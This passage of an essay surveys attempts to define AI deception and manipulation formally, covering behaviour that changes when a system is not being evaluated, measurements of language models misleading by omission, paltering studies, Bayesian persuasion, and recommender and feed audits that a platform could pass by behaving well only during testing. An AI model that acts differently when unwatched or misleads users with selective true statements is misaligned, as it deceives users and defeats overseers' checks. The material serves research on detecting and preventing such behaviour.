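where I(A; B) is the amount of information that behaviour gives about the goal. Suppose a gardener is equally likely to prefer flowers or grass. If it always plants flowers when watched and otherwise plants what it prefers, its behaviour reveals nothing in the first case and one bit in the second.

The formula gives a number, but it requires a probability distribution over goals. If a gardener's goal is already known, its behaviour adds no information about that goal, and both sides are zero. A gardener also meets the condition without misleading anybody if it follows the owner's instructions while she is at home and has her permission to plant what it likes when she is away. Young proposes an experiment in a simple simulated world, where a system earns extra reward for collecting certain items only when nobody is evaluating it.

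### Finding out what a speaker believes

A test that infers belief from behaviour can confuse what people think with what they have at stake. Ida, the traveller who can insure a flight for €30 against a loss of €100, buys insurance when the chance of a late flight is 40 per cent. She would also buy it if she knew the flight would be late, but not if she knew it would be on time. By the test in the causal definition, she therefore believes it will be late, although she thinks it will probably be on time.

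Suppose an app publishes truthful forecasts of flight delays in order to sell insurance, and Ida wouldn't insure any flights without them. She insures a flight because the app forecasts a 40 per cent chance of delay, and the flight leaves on time. The app has intentionally caused her decision, and she has a "false belief" that the app does not share, so the definition counts an honest forecast as deception. Treating beliefs as probabilities would avoid this, but someone would then have to measure those probabilities.

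*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures a language model's belief by asking it an easier question. The model first gets a list of who can contact whom and has to say whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In some problems the chain has a missing link. The same conversation includes a shorter question that depends on the same link, and the model's answer to that question counts as its belief. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people are more likely to reveal what they believe when a question takes little mental effort.

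The "deceptive behaviour" score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The "deceptive intention" score measures whether its errors favour one kind of answer. If a model answers 90 per cent of complete chains correctly but 45 per cent of broken ones, the score is ln(0.90/0.45), or about 0.69. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse to keep a bias towards answering "yes" from affecting the results.

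Wu and colleagues tested 16 leading models. For most of them, the behaviour and intention scores rose together as the questions got harder, and larger models were not always more honest. They acknowledge that neither score is enough by itself, because a model that is guessing can score high on behaviour and one that is sincerely mistaken can score high on intention. They regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception.

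But a model that loses track of long lists and assumes the chain is complete would also get high values of both. It would get the short questions right and make mistakes on the long ones, always in the same direction and more often as the lists grew. By contrast, a model that lied about the missing link in both questions would have a behaviour score of zero.

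## Can true statements add up to a deception?

Wu and colleagues test for wrong answers, but a speaker can mislead without giving one. Sometimes two statements that are harmless separately mislead when combined.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether the two front tyres on a used car match. She thinks the possible cases have these probabilities:

| Left tyre new? | Right tyre new? | Tyres match? | Probability |
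|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No (the actual case) | 0.02 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.18 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.16 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.16 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.32 |
| No | No | No | 0.16 |

At first she puts the probability of a match at 0.18 + 0.32, or 50 per cent. If she hears only that the left tyre is new, the first three cases remain. Their total probability is 0.36, and matching tyres account for half of it, so she stays at 50 per cent. The same is true if she hears only that the right tyre is new. But if she hears that both are new, only the first two cases remain, and her probability rises to 0.18/0.20, or 90 per cent. In fact somebody bought the two tyres separately, and they don't match.

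Both statements are true, and neither changes her belief about the match when she hears it alone, so both pass a test that checks each statement separately for falsehood or for its effect on that belief. Hearing both moves her belief 40 percentage points further from the truth. Non-deception, tested this way, therefore does not compose as privacy does, where two outputs that each have a privacy loss of zero also have a joint loss of zero.

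Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, including earlier outputs. But the statement about the right tyre is harmless only to a buyer who hasn't heard about the left one. Requiring each statement to be harmless whatever the listener already knows would forbid telling anyone that a new tyre is new, because the statement could mislead a listener who had already heard about another tyre.

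### Lying and misleading

In January 1998 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship". The present tense made this true, because the relationship had ended months earlier. In the 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying from misleading by what the speaker says. A liar says something he believes is false, while someone who merely misleads says something he believes is true and lets the listener draw a false conclusion. Saul argues that misleading is generally no better than lying, though many people feel it is the lesser wrong.

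*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) uses "paltering" to mean actively misleading people with true statements. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that drove smoothly and had recently started without trouble in extreme cold, but had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. One group chose between telling the truth and saying that it had never had any. The other chose between telling the truth and mentioning only the smooth drive and the cold start.

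Each sale earned a dollar. The truth had a 30 per cent chance of producing a sale, the palter 60 per cent and the lie 80 per cent. Although lying paid better, 71 per cent of the second group paltered and only 55 per cent of the first group lied. People also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

In another experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was really an actor working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial use than for housing, and the owner asked what the buyer planned. Some buyers admitted they planned a commercial development, and some said they planned housing. Others said, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property.

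| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price owners would accept | Honesty rating after owners learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

None of the differences between the palter and the lie was statistically significant. A definition based on whether sentences are true would treat the buyer who paltered differently from the buyer who lied, although they had much the same effect on the owners. But people who had not taken part in the negotiation judged the palterer more honest. In an earlier version of the paper, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) showed transcripts to 385 such people, who rated the palterer 3.4 for honesty and the liar 2.2.

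One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data fraud, which Behavioral Scientist discusses in *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research*. On the website Many Co-Authors, Gino's colleagues give unvetted accounts of where their data came from. In the site's *Paper #49*, three of the other four authors say Gino did not help collect the data for the car and land experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

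### A judge who knows the evidence is selective

The tyre buyer reaches 90 per cent by assuming that she would have heard about the new tyres whether or not they matched. But suppose she knows that this seller always mentions a matching pair when he has one. If he says only that both tyres are new, she can infer that they don't match, and her probability of a match falls to zero. The same true statement can therefore justify different conclusions, depending on how the seller chooses what to say.

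Even a listener who fully understands how a speaker chooses evidence can end up doing what the speaker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

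If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he always finds out the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Given this result, the chance of guilt is exactly 50 per cent, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

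The prosecutor can't do better, because Bayes' rule requires the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt to average 30 per cent over all defendants. The judge convicts at 50 per cent or above, so the prosecutor gets the most convictions by bringing the estimate to exactly 50 per cent as often as he can and to zero the rest of the time. He can reach 50 per cent for 60 per cent of defendants, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. The app that used calibrated forecasts to sell insurance on 75 per cent of flights relied on the same arithmetic.

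It would be strange to say that the prosecutor deceives this judge, who believes nothing false and correctly expects half of the defendants she convicts to be guilty. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had no evidence and acquitted everyone. But she makes 30 more mistakes than she would after a complete investigation.

Now suppose another judge wrongly thinks the investigation always finds the truth. The same honest report makes her certain of guilt when the real chance is 50 per cent. The prosecutor has misled her, although his investigation and report are the same as before.

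### Reading silence as bad news

Unlike the prosecutor, who must report whatever he finds, sellers can often keep quiet. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence may not help them. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. Sellers can withhold the score but can't fake it. Buyers pay according to the score they expect.

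If nobody shows a score, buyers expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 2, so those with a 3 show theirs as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 follow. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show their score, so buyers can conclude that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, selective silence would deceive nobody, and a rule against false statements would be enough.

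Unravelling happens only if buyers know that the seller has a score. Suppose half of the sellers never had an inspection and can't prove it. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can then hide among them. Cars whose sellers stay silent average about 2.6, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, while those with a 3 or more still prefer to show their scores. The buyers' estimate is right on average, but a buyer who buys from a silent seller with a 1 will overpay.

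Unravelling also depends on listeners being sceptical. In the land experiment, a buyer who planned housing could have said so, so an owner should have been suspicious of an answer about past projects. Only 8 per cent of the owners who heard that answer concluded that the plan was commercial. Rogers and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson in which buyers who didn't ask directly about a computer's faulty hard drive never learned about the fault.

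A definition of deception therefore has to specify the speaker's rule for choosing what to say, including when to say nothing, and the listener's beliefs about that rule, as well as the words themselves. One could then measure deception as the difference between the probability the listener gives a claim and the probability she would give it if she knew the actual rule. The difference is zero for the judge who understands the investigation and 50 percentage points for the one who thinks it always finds the truth. It is 90 points for a tyre buyer who thinks the seller reads out the age of every tyre, when he really mentions a match whenever there is one.

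This measure has its own drawbacks. Nobody has written down a language model's rule for choosing what to say, and its users hold different beliefs about that rule. A system that gives everyone the same summary could deceive a trusting user while leaving a suspicious one correctly informed.

### Separate prices for lies and deception

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, fix both of these things in a mathematical model and then vary the penalties. One of their illustrations is a job applicant's CV. In a simplified version, the applicant knows her ability a exactly, but the literally correct CV would report a + x, where x is the part of her grades and job titles that has nothing to do with ability. She chooses a report r, and the employer forms an estimate P(r) of her ability. Her payoff is

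P(r) − (c/2)(r − a − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − a)².

The first term is her benefit from a high estimate. The second is a penalty for lying, which grows with the distance between her report and the literally correct one. The third is a penalty for deceiving, which grows with the employer's error. The employer knows her incentives but not a or x.

If a and x vary equally, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model gives these results:

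| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

(The last column gives the variance that remains after the employer reads the report, as a share of the original variance.)

Raising the penalty for deceiving makes applicants exaggerate more but lets the employer learn more, while raising the penalty for lying has the opposite effects. This happens because the employer expects the average exaggeration and subtracts it, so the exaggeration deceives nobody. The irrelevant part x does cause errors, because the employer can't separate it from ability. An applicant penalized for those errors removes most of x from her report, which makes the report less literal and more useful. The employer then gives it more weight, which makes exaggeration more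 tempting.

Reports become almost fully informative if the lying penalty is tiny or the deception penalty is huge. But with a tiny lying penalty, applicants exaggerate enormously, which costs them a lot. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that, when the two penalties are separate, applicants reach almost full disclosure at the lowest cost under a very high deception penalty and a moderate lying penalty. If a regulator can also punish lies more heavily when they deceive, the expected cost to applicants can be close to zero.

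These results count against defining honesty as literal truth, at least where the available words fit the facts badly. But they depend on an employer who knows exactly how much applicants exaggerate. In the second row of the table, an employer who took reports literally would overrate applicants by 0.81 on average, and the employer in the model would underrate a literal applicant by about 0.65. The deception penalty is also hard to enforce because it requires finding out what both sides believed, whereas the lying penalty only requires comparing the report with the agreed meaning of the words. The law uses both approaches. Perjury can depend on literal falsehood alone, while consumer-protection laws recognize that omissions and selective emphasis can mislead.

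### What a language model leaves out

Recent evidence suggests that language models may mislead more readily by leaving things out than by inventing them. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Each prompt contained a fact, a situation with an incentive to deceive, and a question from a user, but did not tell the model to deceive. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average was 49.7 for omission on prompts designed to tempt the model to omit something, and 6.2 for fabrication on prompts designed to tempt it to make something up.

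The two scores come from different prompts, so part of the gap may reflect how tempting each set was. The judge also sometimes counted an answer as an omission because it lacked details the user didn't need. On 120 answers that a person also rated, the judge and the person agreed about omission 82 per cent of the time. Omission as measured here is also broader than paltering, because the study did not check whether the remaining true statements were misleading.

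Luikham also trained a classifier to recognize deception from the model's internal activity. It identified about 93 per cent of fabrications but only 77 per cent of omissions. A developer who relied on such a detector would miss misleading answers that contain nothing false more often than fabricated ones.

Graders have trouble with these cases too, because every answer leaves something out. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a rubric that counts deliberately misleading framing as deception, but not shortened answers, omitted irrelevant details or open refusals to disclose. To apply it, a grader has to decide which details were relevant and why the model left them out, which means inferring the model's rule for choosing what to say from a few examples of its output.

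### Standards for statements and conversations

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a standard that leaves out most deception by true statements. They would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they consider that idea too vague to enforce. Their narrower standard requires systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. The standard ignores why the system made a statement and how the listener reacted, and it almost never requires a system to reveal anything.

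An evaluator can apply this standard without knowing what a system believes. It also closes a loophole in belief-based standards, under which training could reward a system for sincerely believing convenient falsehoods. However, both statements about the tyres pass, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system could cherry-pick its evidence.

"Truthful AI" proposes letting users ask follow-up questions, which it calls truthfulness amplification. The tyre buyer could ask whether she would change her mind after researching the matter herself, or whether a firm of independent auditors would judge the last few minutes of conversation to be misleading. If the auditors have published enough past judgements, a wrong answer to that second question is a negligent falsehood. The follow-up therefore turns the question of whether she was misled into one about literal truth, which the narrow standard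 covers.

This is a clever idea, but the auditors still need a definition of "misleading". The user also has to think to ask, and then insist on a direct reply. The owners in the land experiment asked a direct question, received a true answer to a different one, and mostly didn't notice. A developer could prompt the system with the auditors' question before every answer, which would at least protect users who don't know what to ask.

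A system that examines the whole conversation can catch the problem with the tyres, because the second statement raises the buyer's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. But she may hear about each tyre from a different assistant, and neither conversation would be misleading on its own. A checker would need to see everything the buyer reads and hears to catch the combined effect, and few people would accept that.

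Even with a perfect checker, the assistant still has to answer when she asks about the second tyre. The obvious answer is that it is new but doesn't match the first, and requiring that answer amounts to a duty to disclose. Such a duty needs limits, because no seller can correct every false impression a buyer might form. A buyer may also infer from new tyres that the owner was careful or that the car was recently serviced. Somebody has to list the facts that matter, which is feasible for used cars but hardly for a chatbot that answers questions about everything. The duty can also conflict with confidentiality, for instance when a seller's assistant knows the lowest price the seller would accept.

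For cars, a standard form could fix both the list of facts and the order in which the seller gives them. If the form always gives the age of each tyre, the seller has no choices to exploit. A buyer who reads that both tyres are new and concludes that they probably match will be right nine times in ten. But whoever designs the form can leave out a line for whether the tyres match, much as the prosecutor chose which tests to order. Buyers who understand the form would then judge the probabilities accurately, but some would still buy mismatched tyres that one more line would have revealed.

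## Can non-manipulation be defined by comparison with what people would otherwise have done?

Manipulation doesn't have to create a false belief. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty to get her to change her plans, she may understand the situation perfectly well, but she chooses differently than she otherwise would have. A definition of non-manipulation could therefore limit how much a system changes what people do. Differential privacy might be a model, because it also limits a causal effect.

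### Privacy as a limit on causal effect

Suppose Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease, and Byron has the disease exactly when Ada does. The survey uses the same two coins as the one about taxes, so ε is ln 3. As with one person who answers twice, two "yes" answers are 9 times as likely if both have the disease as if neither does. This seems to break the promise that Ada's data can change any probability by a factor of at most 3.

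Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, use a similar example to explain that the promise concerns causes and not correlations. If someone changes Ada's record by hand and leaves Byron's alone, the probability of two "yes" answers changes by a factor of exactly 3. They prove that a program is ε-differentially private exactly when, for every possible population, every person i and any two values d and d′ of that person's record,

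Pr[output = o | do(record i = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output = o | do(record i = d′)].

At ε = 0 the record has no effect, which is noninterference. The limit applies to Ada's record, not to her health. A change in her genes would change both her record and Byron's, so its effect could be as large as 2ε.

The definition of differential privacy could be adapted to non-manipulation by replacing the record with an AI system's message and the output with a person's choice. No message could then make any choice more than e^ε times as likely as another message would. But if a flood warning raises the chance that someone leaves home tonight from 1 to 95 per cent, allowing it requires an ε of about 4.6, which would also allow a burglar's forged warning with the same effect. Because a limit on all influence can't distinguish the real warning from the forged one, researchers have looked for narrower conditions.

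### Removing the reason to influence

One approach is to remove what a system gains from influencing people. The recommender from earlier has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion because stirring the user up brings it more clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original tastes. That model could be trained, for instance, on how many clicks each post would get if people saw it alone. The system then gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinion.

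*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this idea. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer picks a default action and works out what the delicate state would be if that action were taken. Training then scores every action as if the delicate state had that value, regardless of the action's real effect on it. In this modified model, no path runs from the action to the delicate state, so the agent cannot have a control incentive on that state.

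This can make little difference in the recommender example. The user clicks on a political post with probability 0.5 when stirred up and 0.3 when calm, and on an apolitical post with probability 0.2. If the default is an apolitical post, which leaves the user calm, the political post scores 0.3 and the apolitical one 0.2. The system therefore still shows the political post. It no longer has a reason to stir the user up, but still does so as a side effect.

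Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. A single bad example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is an unsolved problem.

The choice of default action also implicitly sets the baseline. Suppose calm users clicked on political posts with a probability of 0.1. If the default were an apolitical post, the system would show apolitical posts, because 0.2 is more than 0.1. But if the default were the political posts that the platform already shows, the user would count as stirred up, and the system would show political posts, because 0.5 is more than 0.2.

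In another of their examples, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and earns 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the second agent accidentally knocks the person in through a random action, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less appealing in a chatbot that accidentally upsets a user and then takes advantage of the user's distress.

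They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. They tried three baselines: the users' original tastes, the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, and an assumed natural drift. With each baseline, tastes changed more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Tastes still changed, as they did even when the recommender chose everything at random. Outside a simulation, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs beyond a single time step, so a designer has to add assumptions.

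Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive is also a poor test for manipulation. An untrained system could manipulate somebody by chance, without any incentive to. Conversely, a system that picks maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one.

### Staying close to a natural course

One can also measure how a system changes people instead of looking at incentives. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change its users' tastes before deployment in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what past recommenders showed and what users chose. The model estimates each user's tastes, simulates the next choice under the new recommender, adds that choice to the record and repeats.

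They then compare the predicted tastes with those that would result from "safe shifts", which are changes the designer trusts. The simplest safe shift is no change. A more ambitious one is the change that would happen naturally, ideally in a user who had access to all content and could process all of it. Since nobody can observe such a user, they substitute a user who sees random recommendations.

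The distance is measured by taking the items a user chose and estimating how engaging they would have been to someone with the safe tastes. If a recommender has turned a gardener into a fan of conspiracy videos, those videos score well under the user's new tastes and badly under the old ones. A penalized recommender is scored equally on how engaging its items are under the user's current, original and natural tastes.

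They tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they could know exactly. In this simulation, some tastes made users more predictable, which created an incentive for a recommender to push users towards those tastes. The table shows total engagement over ten steps.

| Recommender | Judged by users' current tastes | By their original tastes | By the tastes random recommendations would have produced |
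|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best of the three on the usual measure because it shifts users toward tastes that are easy to satisfy. It then shows them content that would have bored or annoyed them at the start. The penalty largely prevents this shift but reduces the recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent.

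These figures come from recommenders that trained on the simulated users directly. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model instead, the three scores still summed to 15.52 for the penalized recommender, against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. That is encouraging, because a real platform would have only a learned model. But the method has to assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices, and real people's tastes may change in more complicated ways than the simulated users' did.

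Carroll and colleagues present safe shifts as a cautious screen. A large distance is a reason to look more closely at a recommender, but some recommenders that fail the screen may be harmless. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a system that works to keep its users' tastes from ever changing, which minimizing only the distance from their original tastes would encourage.

### Auditing a feed

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) proposes an audit that doesn't require access to a platform's users or code, which regulators usually can't see. The audit enforces rules of the form "the filtering algorithm should behave similarly under inputs x and x′" for every pair on a list. For example, the algorithm should show similar medical articles about COVID-19 to left-leaning and right-leaning users. The auditor can make up the users, run the algorithm on each pair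 and compare the feeds. These pairs correspond to the neighbouring inputs in differential privacy.

"Similarly" refers to what the feeds lead people to do. Suppose two identical people, one shown the feed for x and the other the feed for x′, then face the same decisions, such as where to eat or whether to get vaccinated. The algorithm is decision-robust if, whatever the decisions are, nobody could confidently tell from the two people's choices that x and x′ differ.

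The auditor tests this by treating each feed as m posts drawn at random from a distribution with unknown parameters, such as the average and spread of the posts' political slant. From the two feeds she computes estimates θ̂ and θ̂′ of these parameters. The platform fails if

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) · χ²(1 − ε).

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much a single post reveals about the parameters, and χ²(1 − ε) is a cut-off from a standard statistical table. Suppose slant has a known standard deviation of 1 and only its average is unknown. With 30 posts per feed and ε = 0.01, the platform fails if the two averages differ by about 0.67 or more. With 300 posts, it fails if they differ by about 0.21 or more.

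The auditor can draw conclusions about decisions she never sees because a decision is a kind of post-processing. The two imaginary people are identical, so any difference between their decisions must come from the feeds. Cen and Shah show that, under some conditions on how people value their options, the estimate θ̂ corresponds to the beliefs of the "most gullible user", who responds more to the feed than stubborn or sceptical users do. If the feeds hardly change this user's beliefs, they should have little effect on anyone's decisions.

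### What passing the audit means

Under the theorem behind the audit, a platform whose two feeds come from the same distribution fails with probability at most ε as the number of posts grows. This protects platforms from false accusations, but it doesn't limit how much a platform that passes can influence people. In the example with 30 posts, a platform whose feeds differ by 0.5 in average slant would pass about three times in four. A smaller ε makes the audit more lenient, whereas in differential privacy it makes the guarantee stronger.

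| | Differential privacy | Feed audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Every pair of datasets that differ in one person's data | Pairs of users on the auditor's list |
| What ε limits | The effect of one person's data | The rate of false accusations |
| Evidence | A proof that covers every output | A statistical test of sampled feeds |

Cen and Shah also ask how much of its objective (clicks, say) a platform must give up to pass the audit. It can pass without giving up any if it has enough content to choose from and its objective doesn't depend on every feature of the feed. Suppose clicks depend on the average slant of a feed but not on the spread. Doubling the spread doubles the largest difference in average slant that passes, from 0.67 to about 1.33. Cen and Shah welcome this because it encourages platforms to show each user a wider range of views. It also means that a platform can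 pass by adding variety while keeping the same gap in average slant between the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning users.

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, use nearly the same test to compare a user's filtered feed with a baseline feed, which is what the user would see without filtering. On Twitter, the baseline could be posts from the accounts the user follows, in chronological order. They let the baseline vary by user, partly because US law makes it hard for the government to define acceptable content. They accept that someone who follows conspiracy theorists will have a baseline full of conspiracy theories, so a filtered feed full of them can pass.

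Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object to building both audits around the most gullible user. Perhaps no real person is that gullible, so the audits could raise too many false alarms. They could also prevent everyone from changing their minds slowly and naturally, because even a slight change in the gullible user's opinion counts as a violation. And because both audits treat feeds as independent, a platform could behave well only while auditors are testing it. Huleihel and Refael instead average the influence over many users and follow it over time. But an average can hide strong influence on a few people, as outcome indistinguishability also can.

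A regulator who wanted a guarantee in the form of differential privacy could require, for every user and every possible feed z,

Pr[filtered feed = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[baseline feed = z].

This definition is near access-freeness with the baseline feed in place of the safe model. Because the bound survives post-processing, no decision could be more than e^ε times as likely as it would be under the baseline, whether the feed influenced people through flattery, fear or good arguments.

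But such a rule would forbid nearly all filtering. If the baseline is 30 posts drawn at random from 300, an algorithm that always shows the 30 most relevant posts needs an ε of about 95. The audits avoid this by comparing only the features in the auditor's statistical model. If the model includes only slant, a platform can fill a feed with frightening posts and still pass.

### What would have happened otherwise?

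Even the strict rule would be only as good as its baseline. In differential privacy, the baseline is a file without Alice's data, or with different data from her. Tschantz and colleagues note that a person typically volunteers and controls her data point, so the baseline is something she could have chosen. Cen and colleagues want their baseline to rest on consent too, since users choose which accounts to follow, but users don't choose what those accounts post.

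The most obvious baseline is the person as they were before using the system. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues reject it because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good. A news app that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs all the time. This baseline would also rate a maths tutor as more manipulative the more its students learned.

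Comparing people with how they would have changed without the system only partly avoids that objection. A student might have learned no algebra without the tutor, so a successful tutor still fails the test. It is also unclear what "without the system" means for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. None of these is neutral. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most, and random recommendations changed users' tastes in a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues.

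Suppose Nina's city will vote in six weeks on whether to build a tram line, and she is 60 per cent likely to vote yes. Most of the people she follows are against it. If her app shows their posts in chronological order, her chance of voting yes will fall to 30 per cent by the day of the vote. If the app instead mixes in posts from the rest of the city, her chance will stay at 60 per cent. The table gives the smallest ε at which each feed would satisfy a limit on the ratio of probabilities, as in differential privacy.

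| Feed | Nina's chance of voting yes | ε compared with her original opinion | ε compared with posts in order of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60% | 0 | ln 2 (about 0.69) |
| In order of time | 30% | ln 2 (about 0.69) | 0 |

With a limit of ε = 0.1, the mixed feed passes if the baseline is Nina's original opinion and fails if the baseline is a chronological feed. The other feed does the reverse. Both baselines are reasonable, since one protects the opinion she already had and the other protects the influence of people she chose to follow. Adding the two distances, much as Carroll and colleagues add their penalties, gives both feeds the same total. A random selection of the city's posts might leave her at 45 per cent, and both feeds would fail against that baseline.

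None of these figures depends on what the posts contain. The table would be the same if Nina's friends were spreading a false rumour about the cost of the tram and the mixed feed corrected it. It would also be the same if they were right about the cost and the mixed feed kept her at 60 per cent by burying their posts under frightening stories about traffic accidents.

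## Is manipulation too value-laden to define without context?

The distance between Nina's vote and a baseline measures how strongly a feed influenced her, but calling the feed manipulative also criticizes that influence. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty and selfishness, "thick". Thin concepts, such as badness, evaluate with little description. If nobody can separate the criticism in "manipulative" from the description, a formula based only on messages and their effects may never identify the right cases.

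### Can a neutral description replace the word?

Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, separabilists think that calling someone selfish combines a neutral description (she put herself before others) with a judgement that this was bad. Inseparabilists think the description and the judgement form a single whole.

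Many philosophers take an argument by John McDowell to favour the inseparabilists. Suppose an outsider can't see the point of a community's sexual morality but tries to learn its word "lewd". If some neutral description covered exactly the same acts as the word, she could memorize it and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks she would go wrong, because only someone who understands what the community cares about can see what the new cases share with the old ones. A program that checks a formula is in much the same position as this outsider.

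Stephan Burton separates the evaluative part of a word like "selfish" from the neutral part. He analyses "selfish" as bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. But the neutral part still doesn't settle which acts are selfish. Taking a benefit for yourself may not be selfish if two other people could each have had the same benefit, but it may be if seven could have. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors not specific to evaluation can explain why neutral descriptions fail to match such words. "Heavy" also depends on context, since a heavy laptop weighs less than a light sofa. Väyrynen's explanation makes the mismatch less mysterious, but a formal definition would still have to include the context.

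Manipulation may not be a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes that few philosophers define it as wrong. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb seems to be manipulating her, but he also seems justified. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use it to smooth over awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities. But a definition of manipulation that doesn't say whether it is wrong can still rely on other value judgements.

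### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The clearest example would be an advertisement that flashed by too quickly to notice and still made people buy a drink. (Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work this well.) But when Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, so he hasn't completely bypassed her reason. Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence be hidden. That excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know what is going on. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

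Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. On this view, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello into groundless jealousy. But if Irving truthfully warns Tonya that he will sulk unless she changes her plans, most people would call this manipulation even though he hasn't tricked her.

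Pressure accounts explain the sulking well. They place manipulation between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. In one of the entry's examples, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. Iago is a counterexample, because he can deceive Othello without pressuring him. Most defenders of this account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

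Joel Rudinow combined the accounts in 1978 by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Robert Noggle has more recently proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. Cohen doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He thinks influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

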